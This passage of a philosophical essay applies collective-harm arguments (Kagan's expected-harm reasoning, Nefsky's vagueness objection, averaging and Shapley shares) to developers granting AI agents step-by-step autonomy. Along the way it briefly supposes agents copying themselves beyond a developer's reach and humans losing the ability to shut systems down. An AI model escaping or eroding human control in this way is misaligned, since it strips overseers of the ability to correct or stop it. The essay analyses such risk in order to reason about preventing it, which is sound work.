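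Nefsky adds that the discussion should start from how things seem before anyone brings in a theory. Before reading Kagan, most people would say that a thousand unnoticeable increases can add up to agony, and that it would be silly to look for the one that caused it. If they are right, no single increase can trigger the agony, so a torturer is mistaken to calculate the expected harm of his own increase by multiplying the agony by his chance of triggering it.

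Some philosophers consider the matter settled. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, for example, calls Kagan's approach "untenable" for the reasons Nefsky gives. That verdict is too strong if it is meant to cover Kagan's conclusion as well as his proof, because the conclusion could be true even if the proof fails.

### Three theories of vagueness

In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Mattias Gunnemyr tries to get past this stand-off without choosing between theories of vagueness. He takes the three he considers the main candidates and asks what each implies about the claim that one more switch never takes the victim from no pain to pain.

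According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries, but nobody knows where they are. Some exact number of grains makes a heap, and some particular switch, perhaps the 120th, takes the victim from no pain to pain, though not even he can tell which. This sounds incredible, but it lets epistemicists keep classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

Defenders of three-valued logic reject the assumption that every statement is either true or false, and add a third value, indefinite. With 120 switches flipped, the statement "the victim is in pain" might be indefinite. But adding this value replaces one threshold with two. Some switch must take the statement from false to indefinite, and a later switch must take it from indefinite to true.

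Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings and that nobody has chosen among them. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of these meanings. Gunnemyr gives the example of Tek, who is 178 centimetres tall. One acceptable definition of "tall" might start at 180 centimetres and another at 175, so "Tek is tall" is neither true nor false. But every such definition sets some exact height that divides tall people from everyone else. It is therefore true that there is a sharp boundary between people who are tall and people who are not, although no particular height is the boundary. By the same reasoning, it is true that there is a sharp boundary between being in pain and not being in pain.

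All three theories therefore imply that the victim passes from no pain to pain, or at least into a borderline state, at a threshold. Gunnemyr also reaches this result by elimination. Nobody should deny that the victim is free of pain when the machine is off, or that he is in pain when all thousand switches are on. Denying that the argument is valid would mean giving up some of the most basic rules of inference, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". The most doubtful premise is that one more switch never takes the victim across the threshold, so that is the one to give up. Gunnemyr thinks Kagan is probably right on this point and the ordinary view, Nefsky's starting point, is probably wrong.

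### Thresholds that nobody can feel

This helps Kagan less than it seems to, because he needs a switch that makes the victim feel worse. Gunnemyr reads Kagan as assuming that only perceptible differences in harm matter morally, and Gunnemyr accepts this for the sake of argument. The three theories supply a boundary in the meaning of "in pain", but the victim might cross it without perceiving any difference.

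Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, thinks that the way people use a word determines where its boundary lies. Nature helps keep some boundaries fixed. If people became slightly more likely to mistake fool's gold for gold, for example, the word "gold" would still refer to the same metal. Nothing comparable fixes the boundary of "in pain". Suppose English speakers became a little readier to call an unpleasant tingle a pain, and this moved the boundary from the 120th switch to the 119th. The change would not affect what the victim feels at any setting. Three-valued logic faces a similar problem, since a statement can stop being indefinite without anyone feeling anything new.

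The philosopher Bertil Rolf pointed out a stranger difficulty with supervaluationism. The theory makes it true that a sharp boundary exists between red and pink, even though no such boundary exists among the colours themselves. Some supervaluationists accept this consequence, while others avoid it by restricting which statements the theory applies to. Gunnemyr argues that in either case one cannot infer from the theory that the victim perceives a difference between two neighbouring settings.

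Kagan could drop the word "pain" and argue only that if the victim can't tell any setting from the next, he can't tell the last setting from the first. But this follows only if indistinguishability is transitive, as being the same height is, and most philosophers deny that it is transitive. A row of colour patches can run from green to orange even though nobody can see a difference between any patch and its neighbour. A few philosophers, including Diana Raffman and Delia Graff, have argued that perceptual indistinguishability is transitive, and Gunnemyr acknowledges that Kagan would be right if they were.

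Spiekermann takes the majority view and applies it to the torturers. A victim might always feel the difference when two more torturers press their buttons, but never when only one does. Pain could then build up to agony one unnoticed press at a time. This isn't a paradox, because larger steps can be distinguishable even when smaller ones aren't.

Kagan also suggested that settings 66 and 67 might differ when the victim compares each with setting 0. Gunnemyr objects that Kagan cannot assume this indirect comparison will always be possible. "Noticeably different from setting 0" is also vague, and the victim's ability to notice might improve too gradually for any single switch to mark where the difference becomes noticeable.

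Spiekermann mentions a more careful procedure, due to Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore, in which the subject tries widely separated settings many times and the experimenter records how often he reports each level of pain. Two neighbouring settings might then produce slightly different patterns of answers. But the experimenter would still be inferring a difference in pain from a difference in reports, which is the inference Nefsky objected to.

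### Chappell's reply that only the descriptions are vague

Chappell thinks Nefsky has put the vagueness in the wrong place. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, he argues that the world is precise and only the words people use to describe it are vague. He concludes that whatever matters fundamentally cannot be vague, because what matters morally is the world rather than the words.

He applies this to the fish. "Healthy" is a vague description of a population, but only because the health of populations comes in degrees. In borderline cases, each fish that someone takes, or every few fish, leaves the population slightly less able to replace itself. He says it would be odd if some fish had an indeterminate number of offspring. Similarly, people may disagree about when to call a state painful, but how much it hurts is always a matter of degree.

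This is persuasive for pain, and it fits with Hedden's version of Kagan's proof, which compares how painful the settings are without asking when the victim is "in pain". A defender of Nefsky could reply that it may be indeterminate whether two neighbouring settings are equally painful. But then the torturer cannot say that his switch definitely makes no difference, as his excuse requires.

Chappell's reply does require differences in pain that the person cannot detect. A commenter on his post suggested that only noticeable increases in pain matter. Chappell answered that someone with very poor introspection might feel considerably more pain without reporting any change, and that this would still be worse for them. The commenter called this a good point but wondered whether someone could feel slightly more pain without suffering more, because they didn't mind it. That question returns to Parfit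 and Kagan's disagreement about why pain is bad, which no theory of vagueness can settle.

Fairness is a harder case for Chappell. The commenter took up Nefsky's example of two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water, one of whom gets a single drop more. Hardly anyone would call that unfair. Fairness seems to require only rough equality, which has no obvious boundary. Chappell doubts that fairness matters fundamentally, but suggests that each drop may make the division very slightly less fair, or that there may be an exact point, which nobody can know, at which a division becomes unfair.

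The commenter rejected the idea that every drop counts, since having exactly the same number of molecules doesn't matter at all. The suggestion of an unknowable boundary is again epistemicism, now applied to morality. Such a threshold would at least matter, unlike a boundary that depends on how people use the word "pain", but Chappell gives little reason to believe in it except that it suits his view. He says he has no knock-down argument. His reply is strong where a vague word covers something bad that comes in degrees, such as pain, but much weaker where the thing people care about is itself approximate.

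### What Nefsky's objection leaves standing

The two kinds of AI catastrophe differ in this respect. "Mass death" is vague, but each death is a definite loss, so it hardly matters how many deaths the phrase requires. Loss of human control is more like baldness. A company might still be able to shut down its agents, but only if it acts within the hour, or only by cutting off hospitals that have come to rely on them. There may be no exact point at which the company loses control.

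Chappell could say that control comes in degrees, since each step of autonomy may make a shutdown slightly slower, more expensive or less likely to work. Nefsky could answer, as she did about the trillionth of a metre, that a shutdown that takes a second longer is not necessarily worse for anyone. That answer is less convincing when a step makes a shutdown less likely to work, because a higher chance of catastrophe is a reason for concern even if nobody notices the increase. Still, Kagan's argument cannot show that a particular step takes people from having control to having lost it. Whether people would lose control of real systems gradually or suddenly is a factual question about those systems.

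Nye argues that expected-harm reasoning still works when there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful, because philosophers have already extended it to indeterminacy and imprecise probability, and the same methods apply. One possible approach uses supervaluationism. On every precise meaning of "in pain", one of the switches takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain, and a torturer who doesn't know how many others have flipped theirs has some chance of flipping that one.

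But the torturer shouldn't multiply that chance by the victim's whole agony. If one precise meaning of "in pain" starts at setting 120, then moving from 119 to 120 changes whether the phrase applies, but may change very little about how the victim feels. The torturer needs to know how much worse a switch makes things. Barnett tries to estimate this without first finding a threshold, by averaging the harm over the whole series.

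Gunnemyr argues that non-triggering cases would be a problem for Kagan even if they were very rare. He imagines that most of the machine's victims feel a difference at some switch, but a few have an unusual nervous system and can never feel a difference between neighbouring settings. Kagan would have to say that the torturers have a reason to spare the ordinary victims but no such reason to spare the unusual ones, who end up in just as much agony. That seems wrong. But the problem arises only for a torturer who knows which kind of victim he has. One who doesn't know might make an ordinary victim feel worse, so he still has a reason not to flip the switch.

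Developers are usually in the position of the torturer who doesn't know. Nefsky is not trying to excuse anyone, and she argues in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. To use her objection as an excuse, a developer would need evidence that its own series of steps is non-triggering, and the vagueness of the word "control" is not evidence of that. If a later step let an agent copy itself beyond its developer's reach, that would be an abrupt change, even if it was hard to say exactly when the developer had lost control.

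## Averaging the risk of catastrophe over the steps

If a series of steps makes catastrophe more likely, at least one step must raise its probability. Dividing the total increase by the number of steps gives the average increase per step. A developer can do this division without knowing whether the danger would arrive suddenly or gradually, or whether anyone would notice what a single step adds. Philosophers developed this reply to the no-difference argument while writing about pain, thirst and car journeys, and their versions differ mainly in how much they assume.

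### From the self-torturer to the staircase

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a self-torturer who is wired to a machine like the torturers' and receives money each time he turns it up a notch. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so the money always seems worth taking. He ends up in agony, as he could have foreseen. Quinn concluded that standard theories of rational choice need revision.

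Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, replied that Quinn's argument is mistaken and applied their answer to the puzzles about tiny harms to many people. They use repeated trials to add to Kagan's argument the point that two neighbouring settings may differ only in how the victim tends to describe them, not in any single answer.

Barnett tries to refute the claim that one drop of water more or less never changes how much a thirsty person suffers, and his argument doesn't depend on asking the victim anything. Suppose someone has shared 5,000 pints among 10,000 travellers in whatever way relieves the most suffering. Each canteen holds a pint, or 10,000 drops, so at least 5,000 travellers must have some water. If the claim were true, taking one drop from each of them would make nobody suffer more, yet the drops would add up to at least half a pint, which would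 help someone. So the original way of sharing the water didn't relieve the most suffering, which contradicts the assumption that it did.

Barnett admits that a defender of the claim could deny that any distribution is best, because suffering may be too imprecise. His second argument avoids this problem. The 10,000 travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top while everyone else moves down one step. She would gain 9,999 drops, and each of the others would lose one. If single drops never matter, this helps her and harms no one else, so total suffering falls. But there is still one traveller on every step, so if they all feel thirst in the same way, total suffering must be the same as before.

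The staircase also lets us estimate how much a drop matters. The traveller who goes to the top gains a lot, so the 9,999 small losses must together cancel her gain. If we can add up suffering across people, the average harm from losing a drop is 1/9,999 of her gain.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, reduce the staircase to three people, who have three, two and one drops. They assume, unrealistically, that a change of one drop makes no difference but a change of two does. The person with one drop moves up to three, and the other two each move down by one. By the same reasoning as before, this reduces the total suffering. But after three such moves everyone is back where they started, so the total would have to be less than itself.

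They also noticed a way to avoid the staircase argument's conclusion. The argument assumes that a group can't suffer more unless one of its members does, but not every state of mind works this way. When one member of a divided committee becomes surer of her own view, the committee may become more confused although no member does. Perhaps the travellers who each lose a drop also suffer more as a group, although none of them suffers more individually.

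To block this reply, Carlson and colleagues use a case with only two people. Suppose it takes 100 drops to affect anyone's suffering, and Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. First Dee gains 100 drops and Ed loses 99, so she suffers less and he suffers no more. Then Ed gains 100 and Dee loses 99. Each change reduced the suffering, so the pair must now suffer less than at the start, but each has gained only one drop. Someone who thinks single drops do nothing can hardly accept that. With slightly different numbers, the example also works if the limit is vague, lying somewhere between 90 and 110 drops.

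### A lottery over the settings

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, replaces the many people on the staircase with the many possible results of a lottery, so he needs only one victim. A fair draw picks a number from 1 to 1,000. In the first arrangement, the torture machine runs at the setting with that number. In the second, it runs one setting lower. The two arrangements always differ by one setting, so anyone who thinks that raising the machine by one setting never makes the victim worse off should think it permissible to choose the first.

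But both arrangements give the victim a 1 in 1,000 chance of each setting from 1 to 999. They differ only in the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance, which brings agony in the first arrangement and no current at all in the second. The first is obviously worse for him. Elga compares choosing the first over the second to trading a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars for an equal chance of a year of extreme discomfort, with all the other prizes unchanged.

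This version assumes little beyond the top setting being much worse than the bottom one. It assumes nothing about the victim's reports or whether pains add up across people. Elga shows only that two beliefs can't both be true: that no notch makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make him worse off. Nefsky could keep the first and give up the second, but the no-difference argument needs both.

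A similar result follows from Hedden's case of the torturer who thinks every possible number of other flipped switches equally likely. Suppose there are n torturers, and let V(k) be the value of the outcome when k switches are on. Then

expected value of not flipping − expected value of flipping = (V(0) − V(n)) / n.

The settings between the first and the last cancel out, so he should treat his switch as adding one nth of the difference between comfort and agony, however the pain builds up in between. Hedden adds that if some numbers are more likely than others, the middle settings no longer cancel out and the result may not hold.

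### Broome's Sunday drive

Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, responds to philosophers who say that one person's emissions do no harm. He uses an average to estimate the expected harm of real acts whose effects nobody can trace. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's “Against Denialism”*, sets out the reasoning. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a Sunday afternoon drive will lead to completely different weather in a few decades. Typhoons will form in different places and kill different people. The driver can't know whether the result will be good or bad. But emissions do harm on average, and economists estimate how much when they calculate the social cost of carbon. According to Broome, that average is the expected harm of the drive's emissions.

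Someone who accepts that emissions together do great harm can't consistently think that each one does exactly none, because a sum of zeros is zero. The same reasoning applies to the expected harm from steps of AI autonomy, so a developer can't conclude that a step adds none just because the amount is too small to measure.

Bakshi objects that this reasoning would make it wrong to take a breath one could easily skip, since a person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. But the carbon in breath comes from plants that recently took it out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing overall. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this answer because he considers only expected harm. That seems wrong, since the expected harm of an emission depends on whether it adds to the carbon in the air. The example does show that an average can mislead if it covers very different acts. The average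 risk for steps of autonomy may be a poor guide to the risk of changing a button's colour, just as the average harm of car journeys is a poor guide to the harm of a breath.

His other objection is that staying at home also changes the weather, so by the same argument it does expected harm. But the driver needs to compare the two choices. Both change the weather unpredictably, and neither change is more likely than the other to be harmful. The remaining difference is the extra carbon from the drive. Similarly, any decision a developer makes will have many unforeseeable side effects, which matter only if they are more likely to be bad under one decision than under another.

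In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) later estimated, very tentatively, that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. So the harm done by the same emissions can vary more than tenfold depending on what everyone else does. Broome could draw on detailed statistics, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

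### The sum over a thousand steps

For steps of autonomy, the argument can be written as simple arithmetic. Let P(k) be the probability of catastrophe if developers take the first k steps and then stop, and let N be the number of steps in the whole series. Then

P(N) − P(0) = [P(1) − P(0)] + [P(2) − P(1)] + … + [P(N) − P(N − 1)].

The total change in the probability of catastrophe is the sum of P(k) − P(k − 1) over all the steps. Every probability between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the total is positive, so is the average, and at least one step must add at least the average amount.

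Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 1,000 steps together raise the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1%. The average step then adds 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in a population of 8 billion, that is 80,000 expected deaths per step. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so no outcome has 80,000 deaths.

The expected deaths from a step are the same even if the risk is spread unevenly, as a developer might argue it probably is, so long as the developer can't tell which steps carry it. Suppose 10 steps carry all of it. Each of those adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths, and the other 990 add none. The developer has a 1 in 100 chance of taking one of the 10, so the expected deaths from a step are one hundredth of 8 million, or 80,000, as before. The result is also the same if a single step carries the whole 1%.

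| Steps that carry the risk | Chance that a given step is one of them | Increase if it is | Expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | certain | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first step is also a poor guide to the whole series. Removing one prompt from an agent that can do very little probably adds much less risk than the average step, so some later steps must add more than the average. A developer can use a lower figure only if it has evidence that its own step is far from any danger.

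The average also depends on how finely the developer divides the steps. If the developer splits each step into ten smaller ones, the average falls to 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths per step. Each decision then looks safer, but the agent is no safer, because the developer has to take ten times as many steps to reach the same level of autonomy.

### Why it doesn't matter whether anyone can feel the difference

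Parfit and Kagan disagreed about whether pain can get worse without the victim noticing, but a probability can rise without anyone noticing. Each of a thousand pain settings can feel the same as the one before, even though the last feels very different from the first. Probabilities can't work this way, because if P(1) equals P(0), P(2) equals P(1), and so on to the end, then P(1,000) equals P(0), and the series as a whole is harmless.

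A commenter on *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* argued similarly that in Nefsky's fishing village, each extra fish caught may lower the chance that the stock will recover, even if there is no sharp point at which it fails. Chappell agreed that ordinary expected-value reasoning can handle this version, but correctly pointed out that it isn't the case Nefsky had in mind. The commenter's version is the relevant one for AI, though, because developers don't know whether their steps will end in catastrophe and so are dealing with a probability from the start.

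The averaging argument also works without exact probabilities, as long as experts can put bounds on the increase. Suppose they agree only that the 1,000 steps together add between 0.4 and 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The average step then adds between 4 and 50 in a million, which is between 32,000 and 400,000 expected deaths. If the experts can't rule out that the steps add nothing, the lower bound is zero, and the averaging argument alone can't show that the average step is dangerous.

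Hedden gives an example in which the argument fails because the series is infinite. Infinitely many people each have a switch. Everyone spends eternity in hell if infinitely many people flip their switches, and in heaven otherwise. One more flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no single person has any chance of making the difference. Developers take a finite number of steps, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

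To weigh a step's risk against its benefits, a developer also has to compare how bad the catastrophe would be with how good the benefits are. This is hard if the catastrophe is a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, because people may disagree about how bad that is compared with a thousand deaths, or may think there is no exact answer. The calculation then still gives the average increase in probability, but not a single number to compare with the time that users save.

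Another difficulty is whether a tiny harm to each of many people matters as much as a large harm to one. Barnett considers giving a single drop to each of 10,000 travellers instead of a pint to one of them. Even if both relieve the same amount of suffering, he notes, people who aren't utilitarians may think the pint matters more. A theory by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve could explain why. He would ignore a weak claim to help if the person who has it would be wrong to satisfy it at the expense of someone with a much stronger claim, and nobody may take a drop if that deprives someone else of a pint. The case of the drops is not very close to that of an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which a developer might hope to dismiss in the same way because it is so small for each person. The drops would leave every traveller only very slightly better off, whereas if the catastrophe happens, each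 of 8 billion people dies.

The same arithmetic applies to benefits. Nefsky imagines that each of a thousand torturers gets a pleasant massage for adding a fraction of a barely perceptible pain to one victim. She suggests that an expected-value calculation might then justify each torturer's act. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) replies that in that case the massages would do more good in total than the victim's suffering does harm. Someone may find that conclusion repugnant, but their objection is to adding up harms and benefits across people, not to the claim that small acts make a difference. If the total harm is greater than the total benefit, the benefit can't outweigh the harm at every step.

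### When it is vague what counts as a catastrophe

P(k) is the probability of catastrophe, and "permanent loss of human control" is a vague description of catastrophe, so Nefsky's objection that harm can grow without a threshold might seem to apply again. One way to test this is to make the description precise in each reasonable way and check whether the argument still works.

On a strict definition, people lose control only when they can't shut the systems down at all. On a looser one, they have also lost control if they could shut the systems down only by closing hospitals that depend on them. Suppose 1,000 steps together add 0.5 percentage points to the probability of losing control on the strict definition and 2 percentage points on the looser one. The average step then adds 5 in a million and 20 in a million, respectively. Other definitions give other figures, but the average step adds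 to the probability on any definition where the total rises.

Different definitions may pick out different steps as the ones that add the risk. The strict one might pick out steps around the 900th and the loose one steps around the 600th, so there may be no particular step that adds risk on all of them. Elga notes that his own conclusion has this form on some theories of vagueness. Not every notch is harmless, but no particular notch can truly be said to make the victim worse off. This doesn't matter to a developer who has no idea where its own step comes in the series, because its expected share of the risk is positive on every definition. For such cases, Hedden recommends the rule that an act is wrong if it has a lower expected value than some alternative on every acceptable way of settling what is indeterminate.

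A critic could say that the indeterminacy is in the world, not just in the words. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that in some collective harm cases there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role. The same rule can cover these cases if there are definite ways in which the facts could be settled and the total rises on all of them. But the test fails if there is even one acceptable version on which the total doesn't rise. For example, someone might define loss of control so strictly that no number of extra permissions could cause it. The developer would then have to argue that this is a reasonable definition of what people are worried about.

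Crossing the boundary of "in control", like crossing the boundary of "in pain", may change very little, so probability alone can exaggerate what a step does. The solution is to average the harm instead. Let H(k) be the expected harm after k steps, counting a partial loss of control as a partial harm. The sum works the same way with H in place of P, and a tiny change near the boundary then counts as a tiny harm.

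### Steps that lower the risk and steps that interact

Some steps can make catastrophe less likely even when the average step makes it more likely. Anthropic's switch from reflexive human approval to a classifier may be an example, if what the company found about wiped databases and leaked passwords also holds for larger dangers. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 steps each lower the probability by 1 in 100,000, and the total still rises by 1 percentage point. The other 800 must then add 1.2 points, an average of 1.5 in 100,000 per step, or 120,000 expected deaths. A developer with good evidence that its step is one of the 200 has a strong reason to take it. If the reductions cancelled out the increases, the average would be zero, but some steps would still be dangerous.

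Steps also interact, so how much risk each one adds depends on their order. Suppose an agent has neither network access nor permission to run overnight without supervision. Either permission alone would be harmless, but together they would add 1% to the probability of catastrophe. Whichever permission the developer grants second therefore adds the whole 1%, though the increases must sum to 1% in either order.

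The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result when order matters, which is to average what each step adds over every possible order. Here there are two orders, and each permission adds 0% in one and 1% in the other, so each gets a share of 0.5%. The shares always add up to the total. Ten permissions have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for a long series one could only average a sample of them.

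If all 1,000 steps were interchangeable, each would have the same Shapley average, 1 in 100,000 in the running example. Hedden's formula would give the same figure, because a step in a random order is equally likely to have any number of others before it, from 0 to 999, and his ignorant torturer makes the same assumption about the other switches.

A developer who knows which permissions the agent already has shouldn't use the Shapley average to decide what to do next. If the agent can already run overnight, granting it network access adds the full 1%, not 0.5%. If instead either permission alone would add 1% and both together would add no more, the Shapley average is still 0.5% each, but granting the second permission adds nothing.

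## Two objections to judging a step by its expected harm

The average effect of an act is a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing that sets their own act apart from the others. Most people know more than that, and Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that what they know usually brings the expected effect of one act far below the average, often close to zero. Nefsky objects instead that even a correct figure for one act's expected harm gives the wrong verdicts, because it leaves out what else the person does.

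### Slack in the system

Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts.

If we reason about shirts as Kagan does about chickens, each customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, so the expected effect of a purchase is one shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures can estimate that chance more accurately. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that other customers buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, so the expected effect of buying one more is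 about 0.00000006 shirts.

The bell curve is the doubtful assumption, because it makes a sudden craze practically impossible. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a celebrity wears the shirt, after which sales could be anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about 1 in 10 million, and the expected effect is a two-thousandth of a shirt. That is still far less than one shirt, so Budolfson is right about Richard. But it is about eight thousand times the previous figure, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that a celebrity wears the shirt.

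Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like Richard's. Wholesalers sell unwanted meat to dog food plants, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, even if the price changes by a cent. He says these buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. Similarly, if voters know that one candidate has a dependable lead, even a modest one, the chance of casting the deciding vote quickly falls to almost nothing.

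Hedden replies that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If farms respond to fewer changes in demand, they may make a larger adjustment each time they do respond. A one-cent drop in the price of cattle may change nothing this year, but lower profits could persuade a rancher to switch to sheep a few years later. Hedden also doubts that anyone has the evidence that Budolfson gives to Richard's customers, who know where the threshold is and roughly how many other people will buy. Even experts on the chicken industry know neither with any precision.

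Hedden accepts the principle, though. It would be terrible if nobody produced food, but he may leave farming to others because he knows that the world is nowhere near having too few farmers. He also accepts that the principle would apply if someone deliberately kept demand away from the thresholds, as Richard might. Nobody does this for the world's chicken supply, so Hedden has the stronger argument about chickens. A developer that deliberately stops its agents well short of any known danger is more like Richard.

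### A developer at step 100

Suppose a developer is about to take step 100 of the 1,000, and has good evidence that the danger begins only after step 600. As before, the whole series adds 1% to the probability of catastrophe, or 80,000 expected deaths per step on average. If the evidence is right, all of that risk lies in the last 400 steps, which add 200,000 expected deaths each on average, and step 100 adds none. It would be a mistake to use the average for step 100, just as it would be to expect Richard to print an extra shirt for every customer.

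The evidence could be wrong, however. Suppose that if it is, the risk is the same at every step. The expected deaths from a step then depend on how likely the developer is to be mistaken:

| Chance that the evidence is wrong | Expected deaths from step 100 | Expected deaths from step 700 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | about 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 198,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 188,000 |

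A developer that is 99% sure of its safety margin can divide the average by a hundred. Budolfson's objection therefore greatly lowers the estimate, but 800 expected deaths is still a lot to weigh against a few seconds of a user's time. Hedden makes a similar point about meat. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, then buying one chicken is wrong even if the expected effect is only a hundredth of a chicken's suffering.

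As the table shows, a developer that relies on a safety margin to claim a low estimate for early steps can't go back to the average for later ones. The total has not changed, so the same evidence that lowers the estimate for step 100 raises it for step 700. The margin also shrinks with every step. If the figure of 600 could be off by 50 either way, the error hardly matters at step 100, but at step 560 the developer may already be in danger.

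Even if step 100 carries no risk itself, it may make later steps more likely, because users get used to giving fewer approvals and an uneventful step is an argument for the next one. Suppose step 100 makes developers one percentage point more likely to complete the series instead of stopping before the danger. Since completing the series adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, step 100 would account for 800,000 expected deaths, ten times the average for a step.

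Nefsky doubts that consumers have this kind of influence, since turning down one's heating is unlikely to change government policy. The influence is more plausible for a developer, whose default settings reach far more people. It could also work in the other direction, since a developer that takes step 100 under close observation might discover a problem that persuades everyone to stop at 300. So even if the step is harmless on the day, the developer has to ask which effect is more likely.

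### A threshold that will be passed anyway

Kagan's figure of 1 in *n* also fails in the earlier case where a catastrophe has only one threshold, at step 640, and developers are certain to take all 1,000 interchangeable steps. Leaving out one step would at most change when they cross the threshold.

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with climate change. Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, points out that greenhouse gases would keep accumulating even if the world halved its emissions. Suppose your car journey pushes the atmosphere past a tipping point. If you had stayed at home, someone else would have done so at almost the same moment.

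*Climate harms* (Cullity 2019) gives figures that show how short the delay would be. The world emits about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and an average person in the most energy-intensive countries emits 16 or 17 tonnes. At those rates, the world emits in just over a second as much as one of these people emits in eighty years.

This makes a large difference to the expected harm. Cullity estimates it by multiplying the total harm from emissions during his lifetime, projected over a thousand years, by his share of those emissions. He gets a quarter of a death and 290 cases of serious harm, such as the loss of a livelihood. He assumes 540,000 deaths a year, or about one a minute. If his emissions only brought those deaths forward by just over a second, the figure would be about a fiftieth of a death instead of a quarter.

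Broome replies that, because the weather is chaotic, even this tiny delay can change whom a storm kills. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to save lives as to end them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Some philosophers object that a drive adds carbon dioxide, which makes harm more likely. Nefsky thinks that while everyone else keeps emitting, the drive can change only how soon the atmosphere reaches a given concentration. She is right that chaos alone is no reason to expect a drive to do harm, so Broome needs another reason.

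In a reply to critics that he summarises in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, Broome argues that harm is roughly proportional to total emissions. If so, the average harm per tonne is a fair estimate of the harm from any one tonne, and there is no long range of safe emissions followed by one sudden jump in harm. This argument is about the climate, so it doesn't show whether the risk from AI grows in the same way.

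Budolfson also argues that if tipping points were a reason to worry about one person's emissions, they would also be a reason to worry about putting a boat in the sea or boiling water for tea every day. He says one person's emissions raise the sea about as much as the boat does and warm the air about as much as the daily tea. The comparison with tea is misleading, because a kettle's heat soon disperses. According to Broome's essay *The focus on emissions* (2023), about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries or longer and keeps trapping heat.

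Nefsky thinks the best reply to Budolfson is that world leaders might eventually act, and emissions might then peak exactly at a threshold. In that case, skipping any one earlier drive would have kept the world below it, just as any one customer could have prevented the butcher's third order on the day 75 people bought chickens. She considers this very unlikely but possible. Budolfson compares relying on this possibility to going to vote after the polls have closed, in case officials make an exception.

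Cullity's argument suggests that this comparison is too dismissive. Warming that peaks at 5 degrees does more harm than warming that peaks at 2. If we raise the peak from 2 degrees to 5 by a billionth of a degree at a time, some of those increments must add harm. Someone who doesn't know where warming will peak can't rule out that their emissions cause one of the harmful increments. This is improbable, but so is any one customer affecting the butcher's order, and Kagan's argument never required a high probability.

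The same reasoning applies to steps of autonomy. If there is one threshold at 640 steps, a step decides whether developers cross it only if they take exactly 639 others. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that developers will take all 999 other steps, and thinks that otherwise the number of others taken is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 999. The chance of exactly 639 is then 1 in 5,000. If crossing the threshold adds the whole 1% to the probability of catastrophe, the step adds 16,000 expected deaths. A developer therefore needs to be very sure that nothing will stop the series. Whether competitors make that certain is a separate question.

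### What a delay is worth

Even if a step can change only when a catastrophe happens, the delay may be worth something. Budolfson imagines that an asteroid is going to destroy the Earth, and that each person who travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it will postpone the end by a thousandth of a second. He thinks nobody is required to give up some of their last days to do this.

A thousandth of a second of life for each of 8 billion people adds up to about three months, but Budolfson rejects this way of adding. In another of his examples, 10,000 men are about to be tortured with the dial at 9,999. One can either turn each man's dial up by one imperceptible notch or have another man tortured at 9,999. The first choice adds 10,000 notches of pain and the second adds 9,999, yet picking the second would clearly be wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that imperceptible losses to many people,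 added up, are equivalent to a large loss to one person.

It is a weaker reason for a developer to ignore delay, because delays to a step of autonomy can be much longer. If holding back a permission postponed a catastrophe by a day, everyone alive would live another day and would notice it. Across 8 billion people, that is about 22 million years of life, or 220,000 years in expectation if the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Someone might also use the day to find the fault that would have caused the catastrophe. But holding back a permission doesn't delay the catastrophe if the danger depends entirely on other permissions.

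### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

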